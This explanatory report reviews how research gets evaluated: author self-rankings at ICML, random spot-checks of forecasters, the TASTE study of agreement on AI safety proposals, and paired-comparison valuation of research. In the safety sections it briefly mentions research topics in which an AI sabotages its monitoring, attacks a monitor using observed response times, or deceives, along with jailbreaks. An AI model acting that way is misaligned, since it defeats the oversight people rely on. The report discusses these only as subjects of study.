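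Suppose an author's four papers get scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author agrees with this order except for ranking the third paper above the second. The second and third papers each get an adjusted score of 5.5, the average of 7 and 4, and the other two scores stay the same.

An honest ranking benefits an author because the adjustment never changes the total of the author's scores, and a false ranking tends to make them more equal. Su assumes that each extra point is worth more to an author than the last, so authors prefer unequal scores. Suppose an author values a score at its square, and accurate reviewers give two papers 8 and 4. If the author ranks the papers honestly, the scores stand, and the author gets 64 + 16 = 80. Reversing the ranking gives both papers 6, and the author gets 36 + 36 = 72. Su defends the assumption by pointing out that a talk brings slightly more attention than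 a poster, while a best-paper award brings far more.

Su also assumes that authors know the true order of their papers and that reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. Authors who are unsure of the order can still do reasonably well. Su proves that a ranking closer to the true order is at least as good for the author as one further from it. Su also proves that honesty remains the best policy if authors only sort their papers into groups, such as the top tenth and the rest.

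The organiser can't expect much more detail than a ranking. Su proves that authors will be honest under every convex payoff only if each question comes down to comparisons between their own papers. An author with a single paper has nothing to compare it with, so the mechanism has no effect.

### The ICML 2023 experiment

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried the method on papers submitted to that year's conference. Just after the submission deadline, they asked authors to rank their papers and told them the rankings would not affect decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

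Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the researchers tested whether the adjusted scores predicted other reviews better than the raw scores did. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared both versions with the average of the remaining scores. The mean squared error was 2.57 for the raw scores and between 1.97 and 2.07 for the adjusted ones, a reduction of 19–23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

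The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because conferences average three or four scores rather than using one, so there is less error to remove. Part of the gain also comes from averaging noisy scores, which can reduce error even when the ranking is random. If two papers deserve the same score and their reviewers err independently, any ranking cuts the expected squared error by 25%. Half the time the scores already fit the ranking and stay the same, and the other half their average replaces them, which halves the error. A comparison with random rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge contributed.

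The acceptance decisions give more direct evidence that authors know something about the relative quality of their papers. ICML accepted about 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. But for 42% of authors, reviewers scored the lowest-ranked paper at least as high as the highest-ranked one before authors replied to the reviews. On average, authors had estimated a 37% chance of this.

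### Do authors know which papers will matter?

In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the citations that 1,527 of the ranked papers received over 16 months. Papers that their authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14 had the highest review score among an author's papers.

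The study also compared self-rankings with final review scores by splitting each author's papers into a high and a low group by either measure.

| | Average citations, high group | Average citations, low group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, by self-ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, by review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers, by self-ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, by review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

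Su, Collina and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this seems to depend on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other work. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper adds about 3.5 citations to a group's average. Without it, the gap between the high and low groups would be roughly 10 citations for self-rankings and 11 for review scores. The result for rejected papers is more convincing, because the most-cited rejected paper was in the high group by both measures.

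Authors may also help their favourite papers succeed by promoting them more. The results held up after the researchers accounted for self-citations and how early authors had posted a preprint, but talks and personal recommendations are harder to measure.

### The exchange with critics

In the 2023 experiment, the rankings had no consequences, and only 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) replies to six groups of researchers who commented on the study.

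Several critics doubted that authors want what the theory assumes. Koyejo and Haupt, and separately Bengio and Zhang, pointed out that an author may want as many acceptances as possible. Suppose the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6. If the author of the two papers with scores of 8 and 4 ranks them honestly, only one is accepted. Reversing the ranking gives both papers a 6, so both are accepted. Authors might also favour papers by students who are about to look for jobs.

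Wang and Ren warned that authors could use AI to produce low-effort papers just to influence the adjustment. This could work, because a filler paper ranked last can never lower the scores of the papers above it and sometimes raises them. If a real paper gets a 5 and the filler gets a lucky 6, the adjustment gives both 5.5.

Su and colleagues accept that authors may behave strategically, and recommend starting with low-stakes uses. Acceptance decisions resemble the threshold case, where the theory is weakest. The theory may fit awards better, and *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) adapts the method to them.

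Critics also worried about fairness, because long rankings improve accuracy more than short ones. The adjustment cut the error by 54% for the two authors who ranked 17 papers, compared with 15% for authors with two papers. In response, Su and colleagues tried dividing long lists into blocks by topic and adjusting each block separately. The reductions became 38% and 18%, while the overall reduction remained about 21%. Only 24% of ICML 2023 authors had more than one submission, but the method could cover most papers because 77% had at least one such author.

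ICML first used self-rankings in its actual review process in 2026. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the organisers calculate how far each paper's adjusted score differs from its review score. Area chairs see roughly how large the difference is but not its direction. They can then recruit another reviewer or reread the reviews. Ranking is optional, and declaring all papers equal has no effect.

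This design limits the harm a dishonest ranking can do, but the proof that authors will rank honestly doesn't fully cover it. Su's theorem applies to authors who care about their adjusted scores, whereas authors at ICML may care about whether an area chair takes a second look. ICML also averages the adjusted scores from different co-authors. That method reduced error the most in 2023, but Su and colleagues had noted that, unlike the two alternatives they tested, it doesn't generally guarantee honest rankings. A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 is measuring the effect of ranking length, and in May its organisers expected to report findings later in the year.

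## Can forecasters predict what a trusted evaluator would conclude?

Random checks by a trusted evaluator can discourage careless agreement in peer prediction. They also let an organiser run a forecasting tournament or market on questions that no outcome will settle. The crowd forecasts the evaluator's verdict on every item, the evaluator judges a few chosen at random, and the organiser uses the forecasts for the rest.

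### Why a few checks are enough

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and would pay a forecaster $2 on average for each forecast of the evaluator's verdict, with more for accurate forecasts. If the evaluator judges only ten proposals, drawn at random, the funder can pay ten times as much for each of those. A forecast that would have earned *s* now has a one-in-ten chance of earning 10*s*, so its expected reward is

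1/10 × 10*s* + 9/10 × 0 = *s*.

Anything that would have raised a forecaster's reward if every forecast were checked still raises it by the same amount on average. So if the scoring rule is proper, forecasters still maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe.

But the forecaster's income becomes less predictable. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that, under full checking, the reward for a forecast would vary between proposals with a standard deviation of $1.

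| Proposals checked | Average payment per checked proposal | Expected total | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $200 | $0 |
| 10 | $20 | $200 | $30 |
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $100 |

Forecasters must not know which items the evaluator will judge. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, compares them to students who have to study every topic because any of them could be on the exam. The organiser can still check some items more often than others, as long as every item has some chance of being checked and the organiser divides the payment for each checked item by that chance. If the evaluator would fund only one proposal in a hundred, a crowd that always predicts rejection is right 99% of the time but useless for choosing what to fund, so the funder should check the most promising proposals more often.

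Random checks also show how far to trust the other forecasts. If the crowd's forecasts for the ten checked proposals are eight points too high on average, the funder can lower the other ninety forecasts. But with only ten checks, the correction is imprecise. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated average error has a standard error of about six points.

### The Van Nostrand experiment

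In 2019, Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues tested this design with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher who checks a sample of a book's claims to decide whether to trust the rest. She announced the results in *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019).

The evaluator chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's book on the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She and the forecasters gave probability distributions instead of single numbers to show how unsure they were.

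The organisers recruited 19 forecasters, mainly through forecasting platforms and events linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The forecasters received a base payment plus a reward for beating the group's combined forecast. After they finished, Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

The organisers averaged the final forecasts and scored the result with a logarithmic rule, under which 0 is perfect. The average score was about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's first guesses scored about −4, similar to the score for giving that event a 5% chance. A second group, hired through a website for paid online tasks, also scored about −4.

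The 19 forecasters' lead may partly reflect caution. The logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalises giving a low probability to the eventual answer, and the organisers suspected that much of the improvement came from averaging two or three forecasts into a wider distribution. A comparison with a deliberately vague forecast would have shown how much of the improvement came from knowledge of the claims.

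Counting the value of their time, the forecasters also cost about 20% more per claim than Van Nostrand did. The organisers estimated that each dollar spent on them produced about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her, which implies that they provided about 88% as much information per claim. Adding checks on one claim in ten would raise their cost to 130% of hers, so having Van Nostrand research every claim would have been cheaper.

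A smaller crowd might change that, because most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. If every forecaster cost the same, two would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand, or 23% with checks on one claim in ten. But one of the best forecasters predicted first on most claims, and later forecasters could see the combined forecast and may have stayed close to it. Two forecasters picked at random might do much worse.

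The experiment covered only eight claims and one evaluator, so it shows that a crowd can sometimes predict a careful judgement, but not how often. In two smaller, earlier trials on books about the fall of Rome, forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly. Those trials used about a tenth as much forecasting effort, which may explain the difference.

Van Nostrand also saw the forecasters' sources and arguments before reaching her verdicts, although the organisers had removed the forecasts and general opinions. This saved her up to an hour per claim but could have moved her towards the crowd's answer. She changed no verdict when she later saw the full comments, so the forecasts themselves had little extra influence, but the filtered evidence may already have influenced her.

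The comparison with hired workers is weaker still, because the organisers added that group after the first results were in, didn't tell its members who would judge the claims, and got less effort from them. The 19 forecasters may also have shared assumptions with Van Nostrand because they moved in similar circles. In that case they could have predicted her verdict well without knowing much about the industrial revolution.

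### Predicting one person's taste in films

In spring 2026, 113 traders bet on how Clément Lesaege, chief technology officer of the dispute-resolution company Kleros, would rate 16 films. They had to predict each film's percentile among all the films he had rated. Lesaege then watched five of the 16 films. The first four rows of the table come from Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026).

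| Forecast | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Lesaege's own history and preferences | 19 |
| Prediction market | 32 |
| General ratings from a film website | 38 |
| ChatGPT with public information only | 42 |
| Answering 50 for every film | 22 |

The market did worse than answering 50 every time would have. By the measure Kleros used, its ranking of the five films was also as far from Lesaege's as possible. Five films are far too few to confirm Kleros's view that the market's lead over the film website is a real signal.

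The choice of films probably made the market look less accurate than it was. Of the five films, three had the market's highest forecasts, Lesaege chose one, and only one was drawn at random. A market is most likely to have overrated the films with the highest forecasts, and this market's average error was 43 points on those three but 16 on the other two. Because the sample wasn't random, the trial can't show how accurate the other 11 forecasts were.

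Kleros also points out that people are more likely to remember and rate films they liked. A film Lesaege found average could therefore get a low percentile among the films Lesaege had rated. The traders may have judged the film reasonably well but misjudged the scale. A funder could have the same problem if forecasters don't know what an evaluator means by a score of 70.

### AI forecasters and a human jury

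Deep Funding applies the design to open-source software used by Ethereum, a blockchain network. AI models and traders forecast how much credit a jury would give each project, and the money is divided according to those forecasts. In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers received 30 entries in a modelling contest, and traders bet more than $10,000 in a parallel market. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers then planned to use the market to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software they depend on.

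The profits show that some models predicted the jury better than the prices they traded at did, but not that the final prices were accurate. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40% of the time, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict* by Allan Niemerg, who built a later version of the jury's voting app. Two randomly chosen jurors would disagree that often if 72% of jurors preferred one project and 28% the other. So even a forecaster who knew how the whole pool was split could predict an unknown juror's choice at most about 72% of the time.

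Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. When comparing two projects, they typically said that one was five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as another tool, and Solidity ended up with about a quarter of the funding.

Niemerg tried using a language model to imitate the ten most active jurors. The simulated jurors tended to pick whichever option came first and to give round multiples such as five. An AI evaluator could judge every item cheaply, which would make random checks unnecessary, but forecasters could easily learn to predict habits like these. Niemerg's app instead shows human jurors an AI model's suggested verdict and reasons. Jurors found the app's project summaries very helpful, but if the AI's suggestions influence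 jurors, forecasters can earn money by predicting those suggestions.

### Do forecasters learn the evaluator's biases?

The main objection to this approach is that it pays forecasters to predict what the evaluator will say, even when they know the evaluator is wrong. Suppose a proposal deserves 60 points, but the evaluator adds ten because it uses a favourite method. If forecasters lose money in proportion to their squared error, a forecast of 60 has an expected penalty 100 units higher than a forecast of 70. A proper scoring rule makes the problem worse because it rewards forecasters for including the whole bias.

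Forecasters can ignore the evaluator's random errors, since nobody can predict them. If the evaluator in this example has random errors with a standard deviation of 12 points as well as the 10-point bias, a single verdict has an expected squared error of 10² + 12² = 244. A perfect forecast of the evaluator's average verdict has a squared error of 100. A good crowd can therefore be more accurate than a single verdict while still reproducing the evaluator's full bias.

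Forecasters study the people who will judge. In the film trial, the most accurate forecast came from the AI that had information about Lesaege's history. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a model that learns the personalities and preferences of US Supreme Court justices. Predicting a judge's prejudices is useful to a lawyer, who wants to know how the court will rule, but less useful to a funder, who wants to know which research is good.

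Some Deep Funding entrants also focused on the jury. One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used no information about the projects and found the weights most consistent with the jurors' past comparisons. This can average out jurors' random errors, but it provides no information about a project that no juror has compared. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, another entrant expected jurors to change few of the weights that the app fills in for them, so the entrant started from those weights and trained a model to predict only the corrections. This was reasonable, but the resulting forecasts may depend more on the app's starting values than on the projects' worth.

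### Making the evaluator harder to exploit

An organiser can choose the evaluator after forecasting closes, or rotate between several. Yeung and colleagues argue that traders who don't know the jurors' biases will forecast a project's actual value. But secrecy helps only with biases that differ between evaluators. Suppose one of three possible evaluators would add 12 points to a project's score, another would add nothing and the third would subtract 3. Forecasters who know that the first will judge should add 12 points to their forecasts. If they know only that one of the three will judge, they should add the average, 3. If all three favour famous projects, secrecy doesn't help, because forecasters can still expect that bias.

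A panel also makes the verdict less random and cancels biases that differ between its members. Three evaluators cost three times as much as one, but the organiser can keep the budget the same by checking one item in thirty instead of one in ten, although forecasters' incomes would then vary more.

The organiser could instead use the time saved by random checks for longer evaluations. An evaluator who would have spent four hours on every item could check one in ten and spend forty hours on each of those. More time may correct a hasty impression, though not necessarily a firm belief. In the 2019 experiment, Van Nostrand spent another three hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her conclusions hardly changed, which suggests they were reliable but doesn't show they were right.

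Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that longer evaluations may be unnecessary. If the forecasters are already well calibrated, new evidence is as likely to move the verdict up as down, so on average it doesn't change what they should forecast and only makes the verdict harder to predict. On this view, the evaluator needs roughly the information the forecasters had and doesn't need to outperform them. That may be enough to get honest forecasts, but an evaluator who reads only what the forecasters read is unlikely to notice a mistake in those sources.

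The organisers of the 2019 experiment also suggested asking forecasters for both their own opinion and their prediction of the verdict. Someone who reliably predicts the evaluator and still disagrees may know something the evaluator doesn't. But random checks reward only the prediction, so forecasters have no financial reason to give an honest opinion. The organisers considered repeating the experiment on questions with known answers, without showing the evaluator any comments. For research claims, an organiser could include some findings with unpublished replication results and measure the evaluator's errors directly.

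## How far do researchers agree on which AI safety work is worth doing?

Predicting an evaluator's verdict is most useful if other competent people would reach a similar one, because otherwise forecasters can learn only one person's opinion. A few studies have measured how much researchers agree about the value of AI safety work. The researchers' first impressions of proposals matched barely more often than chance, but they agreed more on clear cases that they had discussed.

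### Why safety research is hard to check

Much AI safety research is about systems and risks that don't exist yet. A team might study how to stop a future AI from sabotaging its monitoring, but they can't yet test the method on that AI. Other questions are hard to settle even for existing systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of detecting deception, which requires researchers to work out what a model believes and intends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks involved in managing AI risks lack practical feedback from experiments.

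Some safety work can be checked, for example by measuring how often a defence blocks known attacks. Skill at designing experiments can also be measured when the experiments produce a score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and human experts design experiments for eight machine-learning problems with numerical scores, and a second AI ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the problems were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether someone can tell which problems are worth solving.

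### How TASTE works

TASTE tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, and its data also show how well people agree. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to those questions. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One proposes testing whether an AI can attack its monitoring system more successfully after observing details such as the system's response times.

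Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, they gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Each group of four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements as in a small Delphi group, and scored the proposals again.

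Partners might agree after a discussion only because they had influenced each other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in that discussion. The table covers pairs of proposals written for the same question and leaves out ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judgements | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
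|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |

The rise from 53% to 68% combines the effects of discussion and of counting only confident judgements. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but there were so few comparisons that this could be luck. Averaging the partners' first scores gave only 57%, so if the improvement is real, it probably came from what the partners told each other.

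### How filtering raises agreement

For the final test, Baig and colleagues wanted pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Only 19 of roughly 540 judgements on proposals for the same question qualified, so most of the test pairs are proposals for different questions. In total, 166 pairs qualified, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

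For strongly confident judgements on proposals for different questions, agreement rose from 64% when scores had to differ by at least one point to 79% when they had to differ by at least two. Requiring a larger gap would make almost any panel look more reliable, because it removes the close calls. The final figure of 77% therefore describes agreement on the clearest cases, and a funder who has to decide on every application should expect much less agreement.

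The 77% is also an estimate, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair of proposals. Baig and colleagues instead drew each proposal's score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. This can understate agreement, because a strict researcher may have scored one proposal and a generous researcher the other. Agreement was 83% when they counted only pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

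Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, so the test largely measures whether others share those three people's preferences. Four of the researchers also judged proposals for another 24 questions, with much lower agreement. Baig and colleagues left these out because they considered the data lower quality. They may be right, but leaving out judgements because people disagreed makes agreement look higher than it was.

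However, the proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart. One AI model wrote them all, several rounds of selection removed the weakest, and 72% of the overall scores were 2 or 3. Researchers might agree more about a set of real applications that includes some obviously bad ones.

Agreement is also low outside AI safety. Studies often report agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On that scale, raters who choose between two options and agree 53% of the time score 0.06, and those who agree 77% of the time score 0.54. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports agreement of 0.049 among experts who rated 118 pitches for management research. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports 0.238 among people choosing the better of two research proposals. The comparison is rough because the studies used different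 formulas and tasks.

People may find it easier to agree about a single argument than about a whole project. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a dataset of 1,461 arguments on topics such as philosophy and AI safety, where experts dispute the final answer but can still judge each argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that two experts' ratings differed from a third's by an average of 0.139 and 0.159 on the dataset's measure of error, while GPT-5's differed by 0.204. However, the experts helped build the dataset and had discussed some of the ratings, so outsiders might agree less.

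### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
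| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Clearer proposals and more reading time would probably remove many of these. Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to resolve, but running an experiment or waiting for results could show who was right. More information may not help when researchers want different things from a project.

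In one recorded case, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Each understood the other's reasons, but both kept their original rankings.

### Can AI models predict what researchers prefer?

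Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. The average was 52%. If 19 people had chosen by tossing coins, the luckiest would have been expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some further evidence.

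The models and the researchers were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 got 69% right on pairs from different questions and only 31% on pairs from the same question. This seems to have been an avoidable mistake, because hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

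Critics object that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four discussing it, while the models typically wrote a few thousand words or less. The human figure also comes from people who had talked to a partner, while the models had no discussion. The results therefore show that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, but don't show whether they did worse than a researcher working alone.

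A model that disagrees with the researchers could also be right. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out.

The models in TASTE date from July 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. Other AI systems carried out the experiments and judged their value. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each model had written down. These were not safety proposals and the judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show how newer models would do on TASTE.

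### Valuing research by paired comparison

A preference between two proposals doesn't show how much better one is. In 2022, Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting and evaluation, tried to measure this in two experiments. In the first, reported in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere asked six researchers connected with effective altruism to value 15 documents. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and several were about AI or other risks to humanity's future.

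Sempere used paired comparison. Each researcher saw two documents in an app and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other, and the app then chose the next pair. The answers ranked the documents, and multiplying the ratios gives the relative value of documents further apart in the ranking.

The ratios were often inconsistent. For example, one researcher said that document M was twice as valuable as L, L was 100 times as valuable as K, and K was twice as valuable as J, which implies that M was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J. When comparing M and J directly, the researcher said 33 times. Sempere combined such answers with a geometric mean, which suits ratios because it averages their logarithms. For these two values, it gives √(400 × 33), or about 115.

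The researchers ranked the documents in broadly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One thought the most valuable document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. Sempere had hoped to treat the group's average as an approximate ground truth, but became more sceptical after seeing the results. The researchers had spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant.

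### A statistical model of the ratios

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the same answers and was more impressed by the agreement. In Moss's model, each researcher has a fixed value in mind for every document but makes random errors when comparing two of them:

log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error.

Linear regression then finds the 15 values that best fit all of a researcher's answers. It works as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the documents, and it can use repeated or contradictory comparisons. Moss therefore advises people to answer each question separately rather than try to be consistent, because relying on remembered answers would make the errors less independent.

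Inconsistency, measured by the standard deviation of a researcher's errors, was between 0.86 and 1.04 for five of the six researchers. The sixth researcher's figure was 2.22, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four unusual answers. The errors are in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.87 means overstating or understating a ratio by a factor of about 2.4.

By this measure, the conflict between 400 and 33 is unremarkable. It involves four answers, three in the chain and one direct comparison, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 0.87, their combined standard deviation is 0.87 × √4 = 1.74, or a factor of 5.7. The two figures differ by a factor of 12, which is about 1.4 standard deviations.

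Errors of this size hardly matter when one document is 100 times as valuable as another. But if it is only twice as valuable, a single comparison would favour the wrong one about 21% of the time. This helps explain why Moss and Sempere read the results differently. Moss measured agreement between the researchers' values at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, with individual pairs ranging from 0.40 to 0.91. Much of this agreement could come from everyone ranking a classic paper far above a forum comment, but a funder usually has to choose between projects that are much more alike.

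Moss also combined the six researchers' answers, treating each person's values as variations around a shared set. The result was still very uncertain, putting Shannon's paper at 44 to 10,740 times the value of a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

### Two methods, one person

In a second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six people to judge nine grants by Open Philanthropy, a large US funder. They estimated how much difference each grant had made compared with what would have happened without it. The grants were about four years old, so participants could see some of their results.

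Most participants used two methods. In one, they used the paired-comparison app, this time giving ranges instead of single numbers. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The two methods should have given similar values, but a participant's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap, which means the participant was far too confident in at least one of them.

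The participants then looked at both results, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. The new ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, with higher numbers meaning more value. All six ranges overlapped only between 48 and 54. The widest would overlap with almost any other range. One participant, whose range started at −16, still thought the grant might have done harm.

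Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, because it could have come from shared knowledge or social pressure. He suggests having a separate group make its own estimates for comparison. TASTE made this kind of comparison and found that discussion did not increase overall agreement with outsiders.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a project might help. For an AI governance group at Oxford, for example, Sempere assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that someone would build it in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind would then be the one to build it. Sempere also assumed that, in that case, the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

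Sempere calculated that the group reduced the risk to humanity's survival by 0.081 percentage points, but multiplying the inputs (0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 5) gives about 0.16. A second version that used ranges gave 0.52. The estimates are rough, but writing out the steps makes it much easier for other people to find mistakes and see which assumption they dispute than a score of 4 out of 5 would.

### Noise and real disagreement

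Even when researchers agree little, some proposals may be better than others, and pooling judgements may help to identify them. Suppose researchers would all rank proposals the same way if they had enough time, but a quick judgement matches that shared ranking 62% of the time. If their errors are independent, two researchers would both match it or both miss it, and so agree, with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53, the same rate as in TASTE before discussion. A majority of 11 would match the shared ranking about 80% of the time.

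But the same 53% could instead come from firm disagreement. Suppose that for any two proposals, 62% of researchers firmly prefer one and 38% firmly prefer the other. Two researchers picked at random would again agree 53% of the time. A larger panel would show more reliably which proposal has more supporters, but it wouldn't correct any mistake, because the minority would just have a different preference.

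An organiser could distinguish guesses from firm preferences by asking people to judge the same proposals again a few weeks later, without discussion. Only people who are guessing will often contradict themselves. TASTE asked for second scores only after a discussion, so its data can't separate the two. Sempere's data suggest that both occur. Researchers contradicted themselves by a factor of two or three in a typical comparison, but this seems too small to explain why one person's values spanned a range of 130,000 to one and another's 4 trillion to one. Some of that gap may come from people using the scale differently, which an organiser could partly correct.

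Averaging can also hide a disagreement about values. Suppose half of a panel cares mostly about feasibility and the other half about novelty.

| Proposal | Score from the first half | Score from the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Proposal C wins although it is nobody's first choice. It may be a sensible compromise, but the average doesn't show that it is the best proposal. Which proposal is best depends on how much feasibility and novelty should count, which the funder has to decide.

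Disagreements about the future are partly factual, so people can state them as probabilities. One researcher may expect dangerous AI in three years and so favour work on monitoring today's models, while another expects it in 20 years and so favours basic theory. A funder could ask the panel to forecast when such AI will arrive and, separately, to judge how useful each project would be in either case. People with different worldviews may still give very different forecasts, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the funder would at least know which disagreement to investigate, and could later score the forecasts whose dates have passed.

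## What has been proposed for reviewing and publishing AI safety research?

Researchers who disagree about which safety work is valuable also publish in different places, where different people judge their work. Most papers first appear as preprints, which nobody has to review. AI companies publish much of their safety work as reports on their own websites and decide what to include. Researchers also submit papers to machine-learning conferences and workshops, and post shorter or more speculative pieces on online forums.

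The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new journal about making AI systems act in line with human values, criticise all of these venues. They think conferences overvalue short-term performance gains and rely on rushed reviewers, workshops filter submissions poorly, and traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the field. Preprints and forum posts reach readers fastest, but only a few popular ones get close scrutiny. The organisers have an interest in finding gaps for their journal to fill, though the NeurIPS experiments support their doubts about conference review.

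### Votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Much discussion of AI safety takes place on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site with restricted membership. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from members with a lot of karma (points earned from other members' votes) count for more. A post's score is the sum of these weighted votes.

Karma measures a voter's past popularity, so weighting votes by karma is different from weighting judges by past accuracy. Adding up votes also favours posts that many people read. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 120 upvotes and 80 downvotes scores 40, while a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes scores only 20. Readers can usually see the current score before they vote, so their judgements aren't independent.

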